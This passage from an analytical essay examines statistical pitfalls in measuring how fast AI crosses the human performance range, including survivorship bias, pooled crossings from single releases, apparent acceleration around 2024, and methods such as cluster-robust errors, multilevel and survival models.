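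### Crossings that haven't happened yet

A task that AI hasn't finished crossing has no traversal time, so it usually drops out of the dataset. This makes the average traversal time too short, because the tasks that drop out tend to be the slow ones. In Stanford HAI's 2026 report, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. If AI takes another five years to read clocks as well as people do, the task will add a long traversal time to the dataset, but only at the end of those five years.

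Suppose that AI enters the human range on ten tasks in 2023, and that five crossings take one year and the other five take ten. Someone who collects completed crossings in 2026 will find only the five that took one year. The geometric mean of all ten is 3.2 years, but nobody can calculate it from completed crossings until 2033. Counting a release's crossings as one observation doesn't help, because the slower tasks aren't among them.

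The older list also excludes unfinished crossings, because *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began with a suggestion from AI Impacts to study "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". This flaw is less serious for older tasks, since slow crossings have had more time to finish. Chess could contribute 49 years because programs entered the human range in 1957. A task whose range AI entered in 2020 can contribute at most six years to a list compiled in 2026, even if its full crossing will take fifty.

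Margondai and colleagues find that crossings take one to two years, but they explicitly limit this to cases "where crossings happen" and list areas, such as household robotics, where people still lead. Their figure reasonably describes successful crossings, but it isn't an estimate of how long AI will need on a task chosen at random.

### One reference class or two

Averaging older and newer crossings together assumes that they belong to the same *reference class*, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. There are good arguments both for a broad class that includes every AI crossing and for a narrow one limited to crossings by foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks.

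AI Impacts takes the broad view, at least implicitly. Its wiki page *Range of human performance* groups the times for chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft under the heading "speed of AI transition", as evidence about AI in general. One reason for this view is that the older milestones already span several technologies. Chess programs changed enormously between 1957 and 2006, and Go programs changed again when neural networks took over. If every new method started a new reference class, chess alone would need several. Another reason is that nobody knows what methods will produce future crossings. Anyone who forecasts from foundation models alone is assuming that these models will also succeed at tasks where they have so far made little progress.

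The broad class may also contain useful information about how much human performance varies on each task. If foundation models changed only the speed of progress, tasks with an unusually wide human range should still take longer than others, and the older records would help show which tasks those are.

The main argument for a narrow class is that the process seems to have changed. Contextual AI reports that the time from a benchmark's introduction to its solution is still very different from what it was "before the AI revolution". If the older and newer crossings are two populations, their average may describe neither. In the worked example, the times are 49, 30, 20, 3 and 1 years, and none is close to their geometric mean of 9.8 years.

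The type of system and the date changed together, so their effects on speed are hard to separate. Almost all the older crossings came from specialised systems before 2020, and the crossings by foundation models came afterwards. ImageNet took only three years with specialised networks, which suggests that a fast crossing doesn't require generality. Tesla's self-driving software is recent and specialised, and in METR's comparison it improved far more slowly than general-purpose models did at coding, so a recent date isn't enough for fast progress. These are only two cases, and vision and driving differ in many other ways.

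A cleaner test would be to find when general-purpose models reached beginner and then champion strength at chess and Go. A list of milestones would normally omit these dates because specialised programs reached those levels long before, but they would let us compare the two kinds of system over the same human range. If general-purpose models also took decades' worth of progress to go from beginner to champion, the older times would deserve much more weight.

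For now, the best reference class depends on what is being forecast. Recent general-purpose models are the better guide to how quickly the next one will cross the human range in fields such as law or chemistry. The older milestones are at least as relevant to household robotics, where crossing that range may require new methods and separate engineering.

Someone who wants a single average should therefore choose weights that match the crossings they are trying to predict. In the example, pooling gives the invented release 83% of the weight because it has 20 of the 24 entries. Counting it once gives it 20% because there are four older milestones. Neither percentage is based on a forecast of future crossings. The geometric mean is 4.2 years if half of future crossings will resemble the older ones and half the release, and 1.3 years if nine in ten will resemble the release.

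Counting each release once also becomes less helpful as releases accumulate. Adding ten releases with one-year crossings to the same four milestones would lower the average to 2.3 years. Some of that drop would be justified if the ten were separate evidence of fast progress, but a developer could produce much of it by publishing small updates more often. Keeping foundation-model releases separate from the older milestones prevents frequent releases from outweighing the older record. It also shows that all the example's data on foundation models come from a single release.

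## What pooling does to estimated acceleration

Pooled data can also give the false impression that AI progress is accelerating. If one general-purpose model accounts for most of the recent crossings, a standard analysis can show traversal times falling steadily over decades even though they changed only once.

### How a single step passes for a trend

Suppose AI finished crossing the human range on four tasks in 1995, 2002, 2009 and 2016, taking 20 years each time. Then in 2023 a single release finished crossing it on 20 more tasks, taking one year on each. Neither group has a trend in crossing time, because the older crossings all took equally long and the newer ones all share one date.

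*Linear regression* fits a straight line to a set of points by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Each crossing is a point, with its year on the horizontal axis and the natural logarithm of its traversal time on the vertical axis. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means that traversal times change by the same percentage every year. The slope b is the yearly change in the logarithm, so if b is negative, times halve every ln 2/|b| years.

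The slope for all 24 crossings is −0.138, so traversal times appear to halve every 0.693/0.138 = 5 years. If the crossings from the single release are counted as one point, leaving five points, the slope is −0.086 and halving takes about eight years. The table compares the actual times with the times given by each fitted line.

| Year | Actual time | Line through all 24 crossings | Line with the release counted once |
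|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 20 years | 52.6 years | 36.4 years |
| 2002 | 20 years | 20.0 years | 20.0 years |
| 2009 | 20 years | 7.6 years | 11.0 years |
| 2016 | 20 years | 2.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 2023 | 1 year | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |

Both lines fit the older tasks badly. The first line gives 2.9 years for the 2016 crossing, which actually took 20 years. It fits the release almost perfectly because even a small error at the release would count 20 times, while the large error in 2016 counts only once.

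The usual test of a slope is its *t-statistic*, the slope divided by its standard error. The standard error estimates how much the slope would vary by chance across repeated samples. With all 24 crossings, the standard error is 0.014 and t is about −9.6. If the crossings were independent, a slope this steep would arise by chance only a few times in a billion.

With the release counted once, the standard error is 0.049 and t is about −1.7. Fitting a line means estimating two quantities, its height and its slope, so five points leave three *degrees of freedom* for estimating the scatter around it. With so few, t must be beyond about ±3.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If there were no real trend, t would still be at least this far from zero about 18% of the time.

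The number of benchmarks therefore determines how convincing the trend looks. With five crossings from the release, t would be −4.4, and with fifty it would be −15.5, although the extra crossings add no information about any other year. Without 2023, the slope is exactly zero, so the whole trend depends on that one date. It affects the slope especially strongly because it is at the end of the period.

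Counting the release once removes the false certainty, but the slope of −0.086 still comes entirely from 2023. A single step also fits the data perfectly, with crossings taking 20 years until some time between 2016 and 2023 and one year from then on. By 2033, the line through all 24 crossings falls to just over three months, while the step stays at one year. Only data from later releases can show which is right.

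Unfinished crossings can also create a false trend when tasks are dated by when AI entered the human range. Suppose again that half of all tasks take one year to cross and half take ten. By 2026, AI has finished all the tasks it entered in 2010, but only the one-year tasks among those it entered in 2020. The geometric mean of the finished crossings would fall from 3.2 years to one, even though the time tasks take to cross had not changed.

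### More frequent releases

Progress can also seem to speed up because developers release models more often. Suppose capability rises by exactly 10 points a year, and developers release one model on 1 January 2021, one on 1 January 2022, and one every month from January 2023. The third column below shows the average score of the best public model during each year.

| Year | Releases | Best public model | With daily interpolation |
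|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2023 | 12 | 24.6 | 25 |
| 2024 | 12 | 34.6 | 35 |

The best public model gains 14.6 points between 2022 and 2023, nearly 50% more than capability does. The extra gain comes from the new release schedule, which cuts the average age of the best public model from six months to about two weeks. This gain happens only once, so growth then returns to 10 points a year.

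Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by *daily interpolation*. It draws a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and takes a value from that line for every day in between. In the example, this recovers the true rate of 10 points every year. As another check, Epoch AI used only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which stops a run of minor variants from counting as a burst of progress.

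However, if two releases are a year apart, the 364 interpolated values between them add no information to the two scores. Treating those days as independent would repeat the mistake of counting 20 crossings from one release as 20 observations. To test how stable its results were, Epoch AI removed whole blocks containing 10% of the days, which avoids much of this problem.

Interpolation can't help if the scale depends on the number of releases. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay on measuring AI, gives an extreme example using the rank of the best model. Suppose one company is holding back a far stronger model and every other company has stopped competing. The top rank rises by one if the company releases that model all at once, but by 100 if it publishes 100 small upgrades on the way to the same model.

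### The change in 2024

The strongest evidence of acceleration among general-purpose models is for 2024. Epoch AI extended its capability index (ECI) back to December 2021, scoring 149 models, and kept the 17 that had set a new record. Each of these releases is one data point, no matter how many benchmarks its score combines, so this analysis avoids the mistake in the regression above.

Epoch AI then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for it. The best fit puts the break on 8 April 2024.

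| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

A line with a break always fits at least as well as one without, because it has more parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises each extra parameter to allow for this, and it favours the break by 13.5 to 1. A stricter criterion, BIC, favours it by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI randomly resampled its data 2,000 times, AIC favoured the break in about 90% of the samples and BIC in about 80%. This is decent evidence that growth sped up, but it comes from few points, and the scores from before 2023 are especially uncertain. The analysis also didn't include a smooth curve, which could describe gradual acceleration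 without a break.

METR's time horizons show a similar change. Epoch AI estimates that their growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 75% rise in the growth rate. Both measures show acceleration in roughly the same year, but the estimated sizes don't match closely.

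The obvious explanation is the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In a later analysis of models up to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Their growth has also been roughly linear. This looks like a single change to a faster but fairly steady rate, which gives little support to forecasts that progress will keep accelerating.

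But the scores in that analysis suggest that reasoning models are not the whole explanation. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. Either something else also sped up progress, or GPT-4's score is too high, which makes progress over the following year look too slow. The second is quite plausible, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

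### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 report tested the acceleration more strictly, by comparing how well each curve predicted later data rather than how well it fit past data. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process, a method called *expanding-window cross-validation*. Extra flexibility does not automatically help on this test, because a curve that bends to match random variation in the early data will usually predict badly. The main comparison used errors over the following six months.

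The eight candidates ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. One had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and another allowed one break at any date. The others were smooth curves that accelerate at different rates. Epoch AI applied all eight to four measures:

- The first was the ECI.
- The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on this scale, so acceleration here means that the doublings themselves come faster.
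- The third was a mathematics index, built from answers to individual questions on several tests.
- The fourth was an index based on WeirdML V2, the newer version of the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a constant rate. Across all three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions, with a one-off jump between the lines and growth two to three times faster afterwards. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the data don't establish what form the acceleration took.

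WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests the format may be responsible, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The result is weak evidence against acceleration, since the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

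The agreement among three of the four measures is less broad than it sounds, because the three overlap heavily. They cover many of the same models. The mathematics index uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME competition, and Ho and colleagues list all three among the benchmarks behind their capability scores. If a few releases in late 2024 were unusually good at mathematics, both indices would rise. Like human baselines passed by a single release, these measures are not independent observations.

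Epoch AI warns that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check. The division into reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because at around the same time developers were giving models more computing power to answer each question and using more reinforcement learning. The idea of fitting separate lines for reasoning models also came after people had noticed the change in 2024, and cross-validation can't fully correct for choosing a candidate after seeing the data.

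### How much data it takes to detect an acceleration

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method could detect a real acceleration. They generated models whose capability rises steadily until a chosen date and then rises faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily throughout. One typical setup had 30 benchmarks and 600 models over ten years, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method estimated each model's capability from the scores alone, fitted a line with one break to the best models, and reported an acceleration if the slope after the break was steep enough compared with the slope before it.

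With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, or 10 to 15 new models at 60 models a year. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, while the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

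The method's weakness is that it often detects accelerations that didn't happen. When progress in the simulation was constant, it did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 20% probability to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, which seems right.

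On real scores, the method gave a 1.95-fold increase in growth in April 2024, just short of the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues required. This result adds little to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.85, because both come from much the same data and nearly the same method.

In the real data, the 90% interval for the date of the 2024 break is 17 months wide, so a method may detect a change quickly without identifying precisely when it began. More importantly, the simulated benchmarks kept getting harder at a constant rate even when model progress sped up, whereas the real benchmarks may have changed at about the same time as the models.

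### Whether sharper tests created the acceleration

Lewis argues that the 2024 acceleration could come partly from such a change. Acceleration means that gains get larger, which makes sense only if a one-unit gain is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was only 1.3 doublings. Opus 4.6 ranks higher on both scales, but whether progress sped up depends on which scale is used.

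The ECI's units come from an equation based on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as capability rises, differing only in difficulty and slope. If the curves actually have different shapes, the scores can still rank the models, but the distances between models depend on that assumption.

Lewis then notes that from 2024 onwards, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are good at. These benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average. A steep benchmark is more *discriminating*, meaning that a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score.

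METR's tasks are divided similarly. Roughly the easiest quarter are mostly single software actions that take people seconds or minutes, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project consists of ten steps that all have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of such projects. At 95% per step it will finish 60%, so a gain of 5 percentage points on single steps becomes a gain of 25 on projects. Lewis finds that METR scores began to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly where models have completed the short tasks and start to make progress on the long ones.

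Both measures might therefore curve upwards because newer, more discriminating tests replace older ones. If so, their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

Evidence for this comes from Opus 4.6, which failed some of METR's short tasks. Editing the data so that it passes all of them lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%, even though more correct answers shouldn't make a model look worse. This is probably because METR's method fits one curve to both kinds of task. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. Lewis also notes that WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope.

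The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if AI really sped up while benchmarks became better at distinguishing between models, and the equation handled both changes correctly. Old benchmarks could also look worse at distinguishing between models than they are, because most models in the data are recent and score close to the maximum on them. The comparison of slopes depends on a rather arbitrary division at the start of 2024.

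The objection is stronger against METR's measure than against the ECI. METR's method doesn't estimate a separate slope for each task, so it can't fully adjust for sharper ones. The ECI does estimate a slope for each benchmark, so sharper benchmarks distort it only if those estimates are wrong. They may be somewhat wrong, because the fitting procedure pulls slopes towards zero to keep them stable. Lewis finds that the newer slopes are 1.5 times as steep as the older ones with that pull, and about twice as steep without it. If two is the correct ratio, the index would overstate gains on the newer benchmarks by a factor of roughly 2/1.5, or 1.33. That could account for an apparent acceleration of 33%, which is well below Epoch AI's central estimate of 85% but close to the lower end of its interval.

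Steeper benchmark slopes can also shorten traversal times, even though these are measured in years. As with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, AI crosses the same range of scores faster on the benchmark with the steeper slope. If new benchmarks have 1.5 times the slope of old ones, a crossing that used to take three years would take two at the same rate of progress. A list of crossings would then appear to show acceleration, even if it counted each release only once.

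Epoch AI doesn't seem to have answered Lewis directly, and its April report came out before the essay. Several of its earlier checks do bear on the question:

- The acceleration appeared in all four versions of the data, including those designed to remove the effect of release frequency. This rules out some errors, but all four versions use scores from the same tests.
- The mathematics index gives every question its own difficulty and its own slope, and it still accelerates. This is the most relevant check. Lewis replies that its bend looks smaller than the ECI's, as the artefact would predict, but that is a judgement made by eye.
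- Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. However, this version also assumes that every benchmark has the same basic shape, which is the assumption in dispute.
- They also refitted the scores 100 times after leaving out random benchmarks. Average growth hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year compared with 0.55 originally. That supports the overall rate of progress, but it doesn't test whether the rate changed in 2024.

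A real acceleration in mathematics and programming seems more likely than not, because it still appears in the two indices that allow for differences in slope. Its size is much less certain, and METR's similar result adds less support than a fully independent measure would. A more direct test would estimate the change again using only benchmarks from before 2024. Lewis considered refitting the index on earlier or later benchmarks but didn't, because the data are already sparse. With even fewer scores, noise could hide the acceleration even if it was real. A better option would be to run old and new models on the same large set of questions, covering the whole range of difficulty.

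## Methods that account for crossings with a shared origin

Statisticians have several ways to analyse observations that share a cause. The simplest needs only a label showing which release each crossing came from. More elaborate methods also use failed attempts, uncertain dates and the scores of human groups. None can make up for a shortage of independent releases.

### Giving each release a weight of one

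The simplest fix is to average the crossings within each release, then average those averages across releases. In the earlier example of four older milestones and one invented release, this changed the result from 1.6 years to 9.8 years.

Weighting every release equally doesn't account for the fact that an average of 20 crossings is more precise than a single one. The resulting loss of precision is greater when the correlation ρ is lower. If half of all releases have one crossing and half have 20, the variance under equal weights is only 12% above the lowest possible at ρ = 0.48, but 2.3 times the lowest possible at ρ = 0.10.

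It can also be unclear which release a crossing belongs to. AlexNet entered the human range on ImageNet, but three years later a different network passed the top of that range. If one general-purpose model enters the range on two tasks and two later models pass the top, any error in the first model's date affects both measured crossing times. Grouping crossings by the model that passed the top misses this shared error.

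### Clustered standard errors and resampling

*Cluster-robust standard errors* leave the pooled estimate alone and recalculate its uncertainty. For a regression slope the variance is

Σ_g [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)eᵢ]² / [Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²]²,

where x is the date of a crossing and e is its residual, the distance from the fitted line. The inner sum in the numerator covers one release, g, and the outer sum covers all releases. Adding a release's residuals before squaring means that errors in the same direction reinforce each other. The method works well with many clusters of similar size, and a common rule of thumb is a few dozen.

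The earlier acceleration example has only five clusters: four older crossings of 20 years each, and a 2023 release with 20 crossings of one year each. The ordinary standard error of the slope was 0.014, and the cluster-robust one, with the usual small-sample adjustment, is 0.025. The slope of −0.138 is still 5.4 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.006.

That standard error is far too small. It would be about 0.058 if the 20 crossings always moved together and releases varied as much as estimated from the five points that remain when the 2023 release is counted once. The formula underestimates it because the 20 points pull the line towards them, which makes their residuals small.

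The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole releases, has a different weakness. It draws five releases at random, allowing repeats, and refits the line, thousands of times over, to measure how much the slope varies. The 2023 release is missing from (4/5)⁵, or 33%, of the samples, and without it there is no slope. The 95% interval therefore includes zero, which contradicts the cluster-robust result from the same data.

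In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested single AI agents and teams of agents in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and fitted a regression to find out what predicts success. When they recalculated the standard errors with each benchmark as a cluster, some became 2.9 times as large.

| Predictor of success | Ordinary p-value | Cluster-robust p-value |
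|---|---|---|
| Score of a single agent | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Error amplification × single-agent score | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 |
| General capability of the model | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Single-agent score × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 |

Only two of the six p-values stay below 0.05. The number of tools is affected most because it is constant within each benchmark, so the 260 configurations contain only six values of it. A variable that marks crossings as coming from a general-purpose model has the same problem because it is constant within each release.

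Kim, Gu and colleagues describe cluster-robust standard errors as conservative when there are few clusters, meaning too large if anything. Econometricians usually warn that they are too small in that case, and the acceleration example shows how this happens. The two surviving results are therefore less secure than their p-values imply.

Resampling is more reliable with more clusters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in 703 pairs. Each model appears in 37 pairs, so they resampled whole models instead of pairs. This method still assumes that the 38 models are independent.

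### A multilevel model

A *multilevel model* describes the sources of variation directly:

log T = μ + βG + u + v + e.

- T is the traversal time, and μ is the typical value of log T for specialised systems.
- G is 1 for a general-purpose model and 0 otherwise, so β is the difference that generality makes. A β of −0.69 would mean half the traversal time.
- u is the release effect, which makes all the crossings from one release faster or slower than usual. It is the source of their correlation.
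- v is the task effect. It would be large for a task like chess if the human range there is unusually wide.
- e is whatever remains, such as an error in dating one crossing.

The fit estimates β and the variances of the other terms. It also pulls each release's estimated effect towards the average, more strongly when the release has fewer crossings. At ρ = 0.48, the estimate moves 52% of the way to the average for a release with one crossing, but only 5% for a release with 20.

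Data from a single general-purpose release aren't enough to estimate β. Averaged over many crossings, log T for that release is μ + β + u. The older milestones provide an estimate of μ, but β and u can't be separated. In the earlier example, the average log time is 2.85 for the four older milestones and 0 for the invented release, so β + u is −2.85. β could be −2.85 if the release is typical, or −1.85 if it is unusually fast. More benchmarks would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it is β.

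An analyst can get further only by assuming how much general-purpose releases differ. If their averages vary as much as the four older times do, the 95% interval for β runs from −7.2 to 1.5, so general-purpose models might cross the human range anywhere from 1,300 times faster to 4.5 times slower than specialised systems. Only further releases can narrow that interval much, and estimating the variation between releases requires at least two.

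The task effect, v, has a similar problem. AI crosses each human range only once, so each task appears once in the data and v can't be separated from e. Dating when general-purpose models reached beginner and champion level at chess would help here too, because it would give two traversal times for one task.

### A survival model

Medical researchers use *survival models* when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. These models can also handle crossings that are unfinished or whose exact dates are unknown. Let S(t) be the probability that a crossing is still unfinished after t years. A crossing that took between a and b years contributes a factor of S(a) − S(b) to the likelihood, and one that is unfinished after c years contributes S(c). Fitting the model means finding the S that makes the whole record most probable.

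In the earlier example, AI enters the human range on ten tasks in 2023, then takes one year to cross it on half of them and ten years on the other half. In 2026, the finished crossings average one year. The simplest survival model assumes a constant rate of completion and estimates it by dividing the number of finished crossings by the total years spent so far on all ten tasks. That is 5/(5 × 1 + 5 × 3) = 0.25 a year, or an average of four years per crossing. If the release dates show only that the five finished crossings took at most a year, the estimate is 3.5 years. Both estimates are much closer to the true average of 5.5 years than one year is. They are still too low because the rate isn't constant for these tasks, which can't be determined from the 2026 data.

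To add a shared effect, we can treat each release as an attempt at every task that is still open. The probability that a release completes a given task is

1 − exp(−λdRK),

where λ is the general rate, d is the time since the previous release, R is a multiplier for the release and K is one for the task. A high R makes success more likely on every open task at once. Including d prevents a developer that releases monthly from appearing to progress faster just because it makes more attempts.

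The survival model uses the four exams on which GPT-4 fell short of the median test-taker as well as the six on which it newly passed, whereas a list of crossings includes only the six. But with data from only one release, the survival model can't separate λ from R, just as the multilevel model can't separate β from u.

The analysis also needs to establish whether models still fall short of the human baseline on tasks recorded as uncrossed. Researchers stop running old benchmarks, so a task may look uncrossed because nobody has tested a recent model on it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found eight older question-answering benchmarks with no results for any model released after mid-2024. Recording those as continuing failures would make AI progress look slower than it is.

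### One scale for models and people

Researchers can combine the scores into one capability scale and ask when AI passes each group of people on it, instead of correcting for many crossings. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this with the equation from Ho and colleagues, treating each human group as another model in the table of scores.

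| Human group | Capability | When the best models pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | no date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro is level with the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81. The dates all come from one straight line through the best models' scores. The line rises about 0.8 units a year, and because its slope is constant, the dates can't show whether progress is accelerating.

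The 95% interval for passing top performers runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it leaves out uncertainty about how capable top performers are. The estimate of their capability rests on two scores of 90%, one from the top player on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, and the other from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Moving the threshold by half a unit would shift the date by about seven months, which is more than the distance from the central estimate to either end of the interval. The group labels are also uncertain, since the Lab moved the medallist into the domain expert group in its later work.

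Most groups have only two to four scores, and different groups took different tests. When the Lab included eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI, average humans ranked above domain experts. The average humans had earned their high scores on common-sense questions, while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams. Filling in perfect scores for the better-educated groups on the easiest tests returned most of the expert groups to the top of the ranking. The main results exclude those eight benchmarks, so they reflect performance on technical and scientific tests rather than general ability.

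One reader objected that AI can't have passed these groups in any ordinary sense, because average people and experts still have jobs. The Lab replied that real experts took these tests and scored lower than the best models, but agreed that the tests are simplified and that a model at expert level can't necessarily replace an expert. The reader seems right about the labels, since "domain expert" here means an expert's score on an exam, often under a time limit.

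*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes using language models' knowledge of human populations to extrapolate from small, biased samples to the world population. This could fill many gaps in the human data, but if a language model is wrong about how people perform, the same error could affect every baseline it estimates.

The shape of the scale matters more for forecasting crossings than for identifying past ones. The order of the models is enough to show that one has passed a human group, but predicting when a model will pass the next group requires the distances between models. Those distances depend on the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve, which *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes.

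### Four skills instead of one

By late August 2026 the Lab had built a version with four skills. Each model and each human group has an ability θ for every skill, and each benchmark has a weight a for every skill. The expected score is

c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, c is the score from guessing and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The method is *Bayesian*: it starts with assumptions about plausible values and ends with a range of values for each ability. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did.

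| Skill | Best models in late August 2026 | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human group (probability 85% to 95%) | – |
| Long tasks carried out as an agent | about level with skilled generalists | pass committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | about level with skilled generalists | reach domain experts by spring 2027, pass top performers by mid-2028 |
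| Older question-answering tests | not tested | – |

One release can now produce up to four crossings of each human group, instead of one or several dozen. These crossings could still be correlated, but the table shows that AI passed people at different times on different skills, which is a good reason not to merge them.

The forecasts are much less certain than their central dates suggest, with 95% intervals that extend for years, in some cases towards 2035. The forecasts also assume each skill keeps improving at its recent rate.

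Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the Lab had to add assumptions, such as that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. Even then, the ten runs of the fitting procedure reached two different answers that fit the scores equally well. Six runs produced the forecasts above. In the other four runs, AI was about to pass every human group on agentic tasks but was still below average humans on abstract puzzles. The six-to-four split doesn't make the first answer 60% likely, because all ten runs used the same data.

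The Lab also assumes that each release probably improves on the previous one in its family, and by more when more time has passed between them. This makes the releases in a family dependent on one another, which none of the simpler methods allow for.

### Which releases count as separate

Releases can share training data, methods and staff. Some are also trained on another model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. If these links make releases improve together, the right cluster may be a model family, a developer or a whole period.

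Shared mistakes are some evidence of such links. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

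In the set of 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. The best models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when competitors built them, and these models produce most new crossings.

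Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost everyone. Tieman and Markou corrected for this by using the other models' mistakes to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would coincide. They also measured how similarly two models write by comparing how well their answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together and separately. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks, even after adjusting for meaning and ability. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Dependence between models seems to be a matter of degree, and sharing a developer is only a rough indicator of it.

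Forecasting errors are more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At the average of 0.77, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Other studies typically find correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Surprising outcomes push everyone's errors in the same direction, so the comparison would be fairer if the people had answered the same questions as the models.

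A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes gave the same wrong answers to science questions with high confidence. It used only 46 questions, and a comparison based on the 12 that both models got wrong was not statistically significant.

These studies measure mistakes on questions, and models could make the same mistakes without crossing human ranges at the same speed. But their results still make it unsafe to assume that competing releases are independent. If the average log traversal times of ten releases had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the ten would provide about as much information as 2.7 independent releases.

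The best way to cluster depends on which error matters most. A faulty test setup may affect one release, while generous grading may affect everything from one developer. For estimates of speed, the period probably matters most, because new methods, such as those behind reasoning models, spread quickly between companies. But wider clusters are fewer. Epoch AI's 17 record-setting releases would form two clusters if they were grouped into the periods before and after reasoning models, and two clusters are too few to tell whether a difference between periods is more than chance. A multilevel model can include effects for release, developer and period together, but it needs several examples of each.

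### Galton's problem and Felsenstein's solution

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in more than 300 societies and argued that certain customs tended to occur together. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent, since some had copied customs from their neighbours and others had inherited them from a common ancestor. Researchers still call this difficulty *Galton's problem*. One remedy is to sample a single society from each group of related societies, much like counting each model release once.

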